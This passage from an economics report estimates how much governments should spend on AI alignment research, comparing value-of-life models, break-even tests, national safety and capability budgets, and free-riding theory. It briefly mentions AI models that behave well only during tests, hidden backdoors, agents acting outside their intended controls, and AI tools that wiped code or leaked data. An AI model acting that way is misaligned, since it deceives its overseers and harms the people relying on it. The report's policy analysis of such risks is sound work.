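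Legal rules might fix this, though more research money does not. Varian compares strict liability with a negligence rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure pays for the damage, however careful they were. This can work when efforts add up, if the liability falls on the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, but it is not generally enough for a weakest-link good. A negligence rule works better in that case. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it pays the others' losses if the system fails. The standard also gives everyone a common level of care to aim for, which reduces the danger of getting stuck at a low one. A national court could apply such a rule to developers within its jurisdiction, but the weakest link may be in another country.

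Suppose that, in the worked example, developers' reluctance to use new methods halves the fraction of risk that spending can remove. The global optimum then falls from 20.6% to 10.6% of world income. The country with 26% of the value gets only 54 cents from its first dollar, so it stops paying. An agreement that got developers everywhere to adopt the methods would bring it back to paying 1.1%, even if no other country contributed to the research.

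## How much one government should spend for its own citizens

Calculating a country's national optimum requires putting a monetary value on its residents' safety. American agencies routinely use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a transport or pollution rule is worth its cost. This is the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. It values small reductions in many people's risk, not the life of any particular person. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

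### Jones's estimate

Jones applies this method to AI, supposing a 1% chance that it kills everyone in the next decade or two. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). The sum is so large because it buys all the remaining years of a life. Paid in instalments over twenty years, it would come to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

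The $100,000 is what it would be worth to eliminate the risk entirely, which no programme is likely to do. To find how much to spend, Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. This person should keep spending until the last dollar brings only a dollar's worth of safety. If s is the share of income spent, that happens when

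s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, so that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, and the best share is about 1.8%.

Jones then replaces the guess about effectiveness with the risk formula used in the worked example above. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, and the danger arrives after ten years. The welfare of future generations counts for nothing. The model's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

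| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as the 12.5% figure illustrates, because less money then does most of the job.

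Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from 0% to 2% and varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 13%.

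The zeros come from runs in which the risk is low and spending does little about it. As an approximation, Jones finds that a government should spend nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what removing all the removable risk is worth, in years of income. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The same happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

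### Correcting the units

At the 15.8% figure, the costs exceed the benefits. Over ten years, each person would give up about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000. In return, their chance of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The figure is too high because Jones's March 2025 draft mixes units of time, as described in the previous section. With consistent units, T drops out of the test and the product falls from 3 to 0.3, so the best budget under the draft's baseline assumptions is zero. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still includes the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

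After the correction, the national optimum may still be above zero, because the baseline risk is low compared with expert estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With consistent units and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the optimal amount is about 8% of income a year.

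*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoids the mismatch with a simpler calculation in dollars. The best total spending per person is the effectiveness η multiplied by $100,000. If η is 0.01, that is $1,000, or 1.8% of one year's consumption rather than of every year's. Spread over ten years, the total for 340 million Americans is $34 billion a year, or about 0.12% of GDP.

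Lashkari rightly puts two question marks over the step that sets η at 0.01. That value means doubling the budget would reduce the risk by about 0.7% of its original level, which seems modest, but no one has measured the effect. The best level of spending is also proportional to η, so it would be $3.4 billion a year if doubling the budget reduced the risk by only a tenth as much.

### How large is the risk?

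Lashkari doubts the surveys as well. People tend to overestimate very small probabilities, and the framing of a question can change their answers. He also quotes critics who object that people worried about extinction funded and worded the best-known survey. Jones's 1% is well below that survey's medians, which allows for some exaggeration but not for a further tenfold error.

Shulman and Thornley calculate their own 1% differently, and it covers more than AI. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population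 of up to 9 billion, so an individual's chance of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%, per decade.

More than half of this comes from AI. The same calculation gives 0.58% per decade for AI alone and 0.45% without it. Ord got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. Spreading the risk evenly over a century will understate it for the coming decade if human-level AI arrives early. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI progress has exceeded almost all expectations, but they also mention reasons to think this decade may be safer than later ones.

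Their case for spending more on preventing catastrophes doesn't by itself justify a larger alignment budget. The measures they propose include protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories, which could be worth buying even if AI posed no danger. A government would have to assess separately whether alignment research is worth its cost.

### The break-even test

Nobody knows how much risk a research programme would remove, but analysts can work out how much it would have to remove to justify its cost. In a report published in October 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to AI by considering what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response measures to be worth their costs.

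Take a national research programme costing $10 billion. At $10 million per life, it breaks even if it prevents 1,000 expected American deaths. The required reduction in risk depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Chance that AI kills a given American this decade | Expected American deaths | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 million | 1 part in 17,000 |
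| 1% | 3.4 million | 1 part in 3,400 |
| 0.58% (from Ord's estimate) | 2 million | 1 part in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | 1 part in 340 |
| 0.01% | 34,000 | 1 part in 34 |

Someone who accepts the 0.58% figure for the risk can reject the programme only if they think $10 billion of research would remove less than 1/2,000 of that risk. That is hard to defend if the money would pay for, say, reliable ways to catch a model that behaves well only during tests. If the risk is 0.01%, the programme would have to remove 3% of it to be worth funding, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would.

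On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion would reduce a 1% risk by roughly 1/8,000 of its size, so the programme would fail. But Jones based the effectiveness of spending on an assumption about what an entire year's GDP would achieve, and $10 billion is about 0.03% of GDP. The formula doesn't account for a few unusually promising first projects, so it probably understates what a small programme would do.

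The test has two limitations. Alignment research does little about misuse, so if misalignment accounts for only half the danger, the research has to remove twice as large a share of the misalignment risk to pass. A programme can also break even without being the best size for the country. A $100 billion programme could pass because its first $20 billion did a great deal of good, even if the rest was largely wasted. The best size depends on what the last dollar achieves, so a government would have to repeat the test for each increase in the budget.

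### What research money buys

The break-even test makes uncertainty about effectiveness easier to handle, but someone still has to judge whether a programme would pass it. Lashkari points out that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Such an investment is also hard to separate from decisions about AI development, because most of the proposals he considers would affect how quickly companies build more powerful systems. A government that adopts them gives up some of the benefits of AI, a loss that Jones's model leaves out.

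Economists have estimated the return on publicly funded research since the 1950s, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says the field still cannot answer basic questions about what research investment produces, for whom and on what timeline. Alignment research is harder to assess than most research because its main benefit would be the absence of a catastrophe.

The government could at least improve its estimates of the damage an AI disaster would cause. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help estimate the value of preventing a disaster, but not how effective research would be at preventing one.

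Lashkari suggests handling this uncertainty with a model in which the government considers a range of plausible probabilities and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one. This rule favours spending more if the uncertainty is about the size of the risk, but less if it is about whether research works, because the least favourable case is then that the money achieves nothing. Lashkari adds that information arrives over time, so a government need not settle on one budget for a decade, as it does in Jones's model. It could fund research for a few years and adjust as it learned more, and some of that research would show how large the risk is.

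### Lives, the species and lesser disasters

The value-of-life method treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) considers Jones's call for significant investment "incontrovertible" but questions this assumption. Agencies derived their values for a life from risks such as car crashes and air accidents, which kill only a small share of the population. The public may value the survival of humanity differently from the survival of each person in it. Chevalier's rough calculation from American spending on asteroid defence implies about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the end of the decade.

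That could mean that Americans care less about extinction than the method assumes. Chevalier also suggests that they may find very small probabilities hard to judge, in which case the low spending reflects a domestic failure rather than the national interest. If economists inferred the national optimum from what governments already spend on catastrophes, no government could ever appear to underspend. The argument for counting each life at the usual value is that transport and pollution rules protect the same people who would die in an AI catastrophe. If the value were a tenth as high, a $10 billion programme would need to remove one part in 200 of Ord's risk, instead of one part in 2,000.

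Counting only deaths also leaves out catastrophes that might kill no one, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power, both of which Lashkari mentions. It leaves out frequent smaller accidents too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that failures are likely to become routine as companies connect AI agents to already complicated systems. He cites AI tools that leaked sensitive data, wiped a company's code or disrupted online services. Some plausible accidents would cost billions of dollars, and enough of them could cancel out much of the economic benefit of AI.

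A country that handles AI accidents well may do better in the long run than one that was first to develop the most powerful systems. This gives a government a reason to spend that doesn't depend on any estimate of extinction risk, and its own residents would keep much of the benefit. But much of what Jackson recommends concerns how people deploy AI and how well institutions recover when it fails, so only some of the money would go to alignment research.

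### Money and computing power

A large budget will achieve little if researchers cannot get what they need to do the work. Spending Jones's 15.8% of GDP on research would be about sixteen times total American investment in AI, which Lashkari puts at about 1% of GDP, and there are nowhere near enough alignment researchers to use it. Jones's figure makes more sense as the total sacrifice a country should accept, including slower growth, than as a research budget. Covid-19 "spending" was also mostly lost activity rather than money the government paid out.

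Computing power may be scarcer than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% when development goes ahead at full speed, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how safety knowledge reduces danger, but they suggest that reallocating resources inside companies could matter a great deal, and a university grant would not change that allocation.

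This affects how a government should spend more than it affects whether it should. It could buy computing time for outside researchers or require companies to set some aside. A requirement would cost the treasury little, but customers would get worse service, a loss that belongs in the national optimum even though it appears in no budget. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, to fund safety research. The tax would also make computing power more expensive for capability work. Money probably still limits some research, since several respondents to the expert survey described earlier named funding for top talent as the main obstacle.

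### Other countries' spending

Jones's model has only one decision-maker, so nobody in it can rely on someone else to pay. Chevalier extends it by assuming that each national government spends on its own citizens' behalf in proportion to its GDP. She warns that other countries may free-ride on American alignment research. If the United States restricted AI development instead, some countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage.

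She also questions the comparison with Covid-19. A government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, and people who stay at home mainly protect themselves, but no country can keep the benefit of preventing human extinction to itself. This difference has a limited effect on the best level of national spending, because the calculations above already leave out foreign lives, and Americans gain just as much from their own survival if everyone else survives too.

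Other countries' spending matters more, because the $34 billion a year from Lashkari's calculation includes their contributions. If other governments spent $10 billion a year on equally useful research, the optimal amount for the United States to spend would fall to $24 billion. For a country with a tenth of America's population and the same value of life, the optimal total would be only $3.4 billion, so its own optimal spending would be zero once the United States spent more than that.

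## What governments spend on alignment and on AI capability

Measuring the domestic gap requires knowing what each country spends on alignment research, but published government budgets rarely list it separately. The money is part of the funding for AI security institutes, research agencies and general AI programmes, which also pay for other things.

The total for government spending on alignment depends on what you count. A strict count includes only alignment research. A wider one includes all AI safety research, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The widest includes everything a government labels AI security, which can extend to hospital computer systems and treatments for dangerous infections. The total also depends on whether the figures are promises, budgets or money already spent, and on how many years they cover.

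### The UK package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, a few days before its annual Budget, the British government announced more than £600 million for AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the larger sums below, and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists the smaller ones. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports the items in the last two rows, which came with the Budget on 28 October.

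| Item | Amount | Period given | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | None | AI safety research, including some alignment research |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | None | Other security |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | None | Other security |
| Centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £70m | None | Other security |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | None | Capability |
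| Sovereign AI's R&D procurement scheme | £60m | None | Capability |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | None | Capability |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | None | Capability |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years | Economic research |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10m a year | Annual | Economic research |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | None | Other security, close to AI safety |
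| Cyber security for public services | £24m | None | Other security |

The items announced on 24 October total about £616 million, counting one year of the research on jobs. HM Treasury labels £415 million of this, or two-thirds, "AI Security". The AI Security Institute receives £120 million, or 19% of the total, and some of it goes to alignment research.

Biosecurity is the largest item. A new laboratory will receive £100 million to detect biological threats using AI, and the other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. This could save many lives, including in an outbreak that someone used AI to cause. But the laboratory's scientists will use AI as a tool rather than study whether it does what people intend, and much of their work would be worth funding even if AI posed no danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in credits for using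 their models, but this isn't public spending, and the credits may cost the companies much less than their face value to provide.

The £130 million for cyber defence responds to a real problem. Stan notes that software flaws had just taken government websites across Europe offline, and that according to the AI minister, AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. But the weaknesses are mostly in ordinary software, not AI models. The Cyber Shield is also partly industrial policy, since it includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies.

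The National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. Its job is to detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls. Developing ways to detect such agents is alignment research, but running a monitoring service is not, and the £40 million could go mostly to either.

The AI Security Institute also does a lot besides alignment research. According to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2026)), the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has more than 100 technical staff. The report describes the institute's main publication of the year as a review of what AI systems can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme, with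 grants of up to £200,000, on topics such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The institute's Alignment Project, a separate grant programme, is closer to the strict definition.

If we guess that a quarter of the new £120 million will go to alignment research, that is £30 million, or about 5% of the package. The same announcement could therefore be used to claim that two-thirds, a fifth or a twentieth of Britain's new AI money is for safety.

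### Promises, budgets and spending

HM Treasury does not say what period the institute's £120 million covers. Its *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and their capital budgets until 2029–30. The British government counts research as capital spending, so the money may have to last until March 2030. It would add £40 million a year if spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027. If the institute received it all in one year, its budget would triple and then fall back.

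Before the extra £120 million, DSIT had planned to cut the institute's budget by 9%, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, and then hold it there for three more years while prices rose. With the new money, the annual budget could reach about £100 million.

Funding of £60 million a year for four years totals £240 million. Several announcements include this sum, so adding them up would count the same money more than once. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and a UK government statement lists it among the science department's research allocations.

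Agencies don't always spend their full budgets. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds high-risk research in many fields, including some on AI safety. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* gives the agency a capital budget of £183.7 million, but it spent only £152 million that year. The department's breakdown of actual spending by organisation doesn't list the AI Security Institute separately, so the £66 million is what the institute was due to receive and may differ from what it spent. Its spending may become harder to track if it becomes part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reports it will.

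Unequal periods also distort comparisons between countries. In September 2024, Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* reported that the United States had announced at most $10 million for its AI safety institute, less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs. Those totals covered different numbers of years, and the organisation acknowledged that on an annual basis American funding looked "middling at best" rather than last. For the EU, which had not specified a period, it had to assume five years. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest. When it appeared, France and Japan had not announced budgets, and South Korea and Australia were still planning their institutes.

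### Annual figures

The table compares the closest available figure for safety research with public spending on AI capability. The Canadian and Indian rows show the planned spending that those governments announced in 2024, divided evenly over five years.

| Country | Safety research, per year | Capability, per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m in 2025–26; £60m planned for 2026–27 before the October addition | At least £440m, 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
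| United States | About $15m in 2026; $27m requested for 2027 | About $2.9bn in federal AI contracts |
| Canada | C$10m | C$460m |
| India | ₹41m | ₹20bn |

This comparison omits the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and China because it lacks a current safety spending figure for any of them. They may well publish one, so their omission does not mean they spend nothing.

None of the safety figures is for alignment research alone. The British, American and Canadian figures are the budgets of whole institutes. The Indian figure is for the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national AI programme, and also covers subjects such as privacy and bias.

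These figures also leave out research agencies. Including ARIA's £152 million would more than triple the British figure, but most of the agency's work has nothing to do with AI safety. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, both support relevant projects within broader programmes. The federal total for AI safety research is therefore higher than $15 million, but it does not appear as a single budget line.

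The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan that a government technology fund is spreading over two years.

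IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. A minimal version, with basic tests and standards but little contact with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the White House has requested for 2027. The White House made that request before the release of two models whose hacking abilities, in IFP's view, showed how unprepared the government was.

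Even the $84 million version would include little alignment research. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, tracking AI progress and running the tests $13.7 million, and sharing findings and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million. The item closest to alignment is $3.5 million to bring in technical experts from outside government, who would work partly with researchers on understanding and controlling AI systems. Most of the rest would pay for support staff, contracts and computing. Some of the testing might also count as alignment research, since IFP describes finding hidden backdoors in models as an open research problem.

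IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does, but that looks too high. The £66 million Britain spends is about 0.005% of its roughly £1.3 trillion in annual public spending, and the same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $350 million. Either figure is many times what CAISI receives.

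### Public money for capability

Britain's capability spending is hard to total because its programmes overlap. The £2 billion AI action plan runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Subtracting the AI Security Institute's £240 million leaves £1.76 billion, or £440 million a year. This pays for, among other things, a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies.

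UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over four years, according to UKPOL, a website that republishes political statements. Some of that pays for work the funder carries out for the science department, so the figure may include part of the action plan. A separate £1.6 billion figure comes from a minister's answer in the House of Lords, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and consists of the £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. The three headline figures add up to £5.2 billion. Subtracting the institute's budget and the repeated £500 million leaves £4.46 billion, and the true total could be lower still if the research funder's money overlaps with the rest. A reasonable range is £1.76 billion to £4.46 billion over four years, before the October package.

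In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for US federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion in contracts that began between September 2023 and March 2026. This is about $2.9 billion a year, around seven times the annual rate in the previous 20 months. The contracts would reach their maximum value of $91.8 billion only if agencies used every option and placed every order.

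The search would miss AI projects whose contract descriptions don't mention AI, and it excludes research grants. It could also include contracts for testing whether AI systems are safe. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value, leaving $138 million for the Department of Health and Human Services and $45 million for NASA. Denford and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to share the results of its military spending. The country that pays for this work can keep most of the benefit, unlike with a published alignment method.

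Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI data, takes a longer view. It counts $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years:

| | 2013–2024 | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $1.6bn | $454m |
| Germany | $505m | $207m |
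| France | $320m | Not given |

The European figures are for contracts, so they probably leave out company shares that governments buy. For scale, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 100 times the annual rate of federal AI contracts.

Contracts are a particularly poor measure of government spending on AI in China, where the state supports AI companies in many other ways. Stanford HAI's count of large AI computing clusters that are wholly or partly public gives a rough indication of this support. By 2025 China had 85 of them, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27, and South Asia 2. The number in Europe and Central Asia had grown from 3 in 2018, largely because of a joint EU supercomputing programme. The count doesn't measure how powerful each cluster is, and safety researchers may use some of them.

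In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing infrastructure, C$300 million to help businesses develop and adopt AI, and C$50 million for a new safety institute. India's cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, including ₹45.6 billion for computing power, ₹19.4 billion for start-ups, and ₹205 million for the mission's Safe and Trusted AI component.

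### Ratios

These ratios divide each government's spending on capability by its spending on safety. The narrow ratio counts only spending on the safety institute as safety spending. The broad one adds other spending that could plausibly count as AI security or oversight.

| Country | Capability spending counted | Narrow ratio | Broad ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £1.9bn to £4.6bn | 5 to 13 | 3 to 6 |
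| United States | $2.9bn a year | 190 | 17 |
| Canada, 2024 plan | C$2.3bn | 46 | 42 |
| India, 2024 plan | ₹102bn | No separate figure | 500 |

The British calculation assumes that the government spends all the money in the October package by March 2030. Under that assumption, the institute has £360 million over four years, and the new capability items add £168 million to the earlier range. The broad ratio also counts biosecurity, cyber defence and the two items added in the Budget as safety spending, for a total of £719 million. Before the October package, the narrow ratio was between 7 and 19.

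The American narrow ratio uses CAISI's $15 million. It would fall to about 110 if Congress granted the $27 million request, and to 34 with the $84 million that IFP recommends. The broad ratio uses the $173 million that CAISI's parent agency requested for 2027 for measurement and standards across all critical and emerging technologies. That figure includes much that has nothing to do with AI but excludes security work in other departments.

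Canada's broad ratio also includes C$5.1 million for an AI commissioner, who was to enforce a law that Parliament never passed. The two ratios differ little because the Canadian package contained almost nothing else that could count as AI security. The choice of definition matters far more in Britain.

Counting only alignment research, instead of each institute's whole budget, would raise all the narrow ratios. If alignment took a quarter of each budget, the British range would become 21 to 51 and the American ratio about 770. Using a different source for capability spending changes the ratios less. Stanford HAI's average of $1.7 billion a year for the United States lowers the narrow ratio there from 190 to about 110. Its 2024 figure of $454 million for Britain gives a narrow ratio of about 5. That ratio uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against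 AI risks* to convert the institute's £66 million to $89 million.

A high ratio doesn't prove that a government underfunds safety. A supercomputer costs far more than a research team, and no one knows what the right ratio would be. A government could also lower its ratio by cutting capability spending, without funding any more alignment research. The better comparison is with the national optimum. Lashkari's rough calculation found that the total spending that would be best for Americans is $34 billion a year, or $3.4 billion if the money did a tenth as much good. Even the broad estimate of American spending, $173 million, is about a twentieth of the lower total, though both of Lashkari's totals cover every way of reducing AI risk and include what other countries spend.

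If free riding drives spending, large countries should devote a larger share of national income to safety than small ones. The budgets allow a first check on this prediction. Britain's institute gets about £22 for every £1 million of national income, Canada's about C$3 for every C$1 million, and the US institute, CAISI, about 50 cents for every $1 million. The United States would need to spend about $640 million a year to match Britain's share.

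Even if Britain spent nothing outside its institute, other American agencies would have to be funding more than $600 million of AI safety research a year to close that difference. That seems unlikely, so on these figures spending follows the reverse of the pattern we would expect from free riding between countries. The American government may be leaving the work to the leading AI companies, but most of them are American, so it would be relying on its own firms rather than on other countries.

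## Whether the United States would pay alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a shared good that it would pay the whole cost rather than go without. The other members can then free-ride. The United States is the obvious candidate for such a member in alignment research, because it has the largest economy and most of the leading AI companies. A $10 billion research programme could pass the break-even test even if only American lives were counted.

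A privileged group can still end up with too little of the good. In the earlier worked example, the country with 26% of the value paid alone but spent far less than the global optimum. Even so, if the United States behaved like that country, it would spend far more than it does now.

### Evidence from military alliances

Olson and Zeckhauser developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) to explain why the United States paid so much of NATO's costs. Deterring an attack on one ally helps protect the rest, so each has some reason to leave deterrence to the others. In their model, defence provided by allies is like extra income. A country spends part of it on other things by cutting its own defence budget, and the more its allies provide, the more it cuts.

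In this model, countries do not keep paying in proportion to their size. Suppose the United States were exactly like Britain but five times as large, and paid five times as much for alignment research. Each American and each Briton would give up the same amount and get the same protection, so each would value a little more research equally. But five times as many people would benefit in the United States, so its government would value the next project five times as highly. When Britain was content to stop, the United States would want to buy more, and as it did, Britain would cut back. The larger country ends up with a bigger share of the cost than of the benefit.

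Olson and Zeckhauser use "larger" to mean the country that places the higher total value on the good, which may not be the richer one. If two allies have equal incomes, the one more worried about the common enemy pays more.

To test the model, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked countries by national income and by how much they contributed relative to their size. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

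| Contribution compared with national income | Year | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members' defence budgets, as a share of income | 1964 | 0.49 |
| The same | 1960 | 0.64 |
| UN members' payments, relative to their quotas | 1961 | 0.40 |
| Rich countries' foreign aid, as a share of income | 1960 | 0.77 |
| The same, from different data | 1962 | 0.44 |
| NATO members' payments for shared facilities, as a share of income | 1960 | −0.54 |

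All of these results are statistically significant except the 1962 result for foreign aid, which covers only 12 countries. In 1964, the United States had 60% of the NATO members' combined income and accounted for 71% of their defence spending.

The negative result also supports the theory. NATO members paid for shared depots and pipelines in agreed percentages, so a country that wanted more of them bore only part of the extra cost. The United States had 63% of the members' income in 1960 but paid only 37% of this bill. Greater American generosity does not easily explain why the same governments shared costs so differently under different rules. But Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the American share was also low because the facilities were in continental Europe and the host countries eventually got to keep them.

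Portugal was the main exception in the 1964 data. It ranked 13th of the 14 countries in income but second in the share it spent on defence. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so a large part of its military spending served its own purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.73.

Later economists extended the model to include private benefits of this kind. They found that the link between size and burden weakened from the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces, which a country can also use for its own ends. Results for the period since the Cold War are mixed. According to a summary on E-IR, an international relations website, critics add that heavy spending can give large members a dominant position in the alliance, business for their arms industries and forces they can use elsewhere. These private benefits weaken American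 defence spending as evidence that a large country will pay for something that mostly benefits others.

### What the United States stands to gain

Alignment research can also bring private benefits, which the United States is well placed to collect. Its companies sell AI around the world and would gain customers if their products were more reliable. It can also get findings adopted more easily than other countries, because most of the companies that would have to use them are American. In January 2026, DARPA brought eight leading AI companies together with officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to draw up a list of research problems.

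Jackson describes competition over AI as five separate races: to develop the most advanced systems, use AI throughout the economy, dominate the global market, gain military power, and avoid a large-scale disaster. He argues that managing risk well can help a country in all five. If he is right, an American government that cared only about national power would still have reasons to fund some alignment research.

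Rivalry might increase spending. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies who distrust each other may maintain larger forces, because each also wants protection from the others, and this partly offsets free riding. Similarly, a government that saw reliable AI as an advantage over China might pay for research it would otherwise leave to others.

### Reasons to hold back

The United States could spend less because other governments are already paying, but this can explain only a limited reduction. In the alliance model, a country does not normally cut its own budget by more than its allies spend. The safety budgets given earlier for Britain, Canada and India total less than $100 million a year. Even if Britain's institute received all of its extra £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News) in a single year, the total would be about $250 million.

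By contrast, the lower of the two rough estimates of how much spending would be best for Americans was $3.4 billion a year, while the United States spent about $173 million on the broad count. Relying on those three governments could therefore explain less than a tenth of the gap. Other countries would have to be spending more than $3 billion a year in total to explain all of it. The true fraction could be higher, because some countries publish no comparable figure and the $3.4 billion covers every way of reducing AI risk. But it would have to be many times higher for free riding to be the main reason for the gap.

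Fear of China explains secrecy better than it explains a low budget, since a government can fund research and keep the results to itself. A government might still underfund alignment if it thought the work would divert computing power and scarce researchers from the race for more capable systems. That worry would matter much more for a programme costing tens of billions of dollars than for one costing $84 million, the amount IFP recommends for the American testing centre, CAISI. IFP compares that sum to the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

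The United States might also delay paying as a bargaining tactic. As in the earlier example, a large country can sometimes gain by committing to pay nothing, because the second-largest then pays instead. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that large allies can make such threats work. The country that values the good most also loses most by withholding it, and even a successful threat would bring only a small contribution from a small ally. They give the example of the United States threatening to stop defending itself until Europe paid more. If the Soviet Union had conquered the United States in the meantime, the money saved would have been useless. A threat to neglect alignment until Japan or Germany paid would have the same weakness if that neglect could lead to an irreversible accident.

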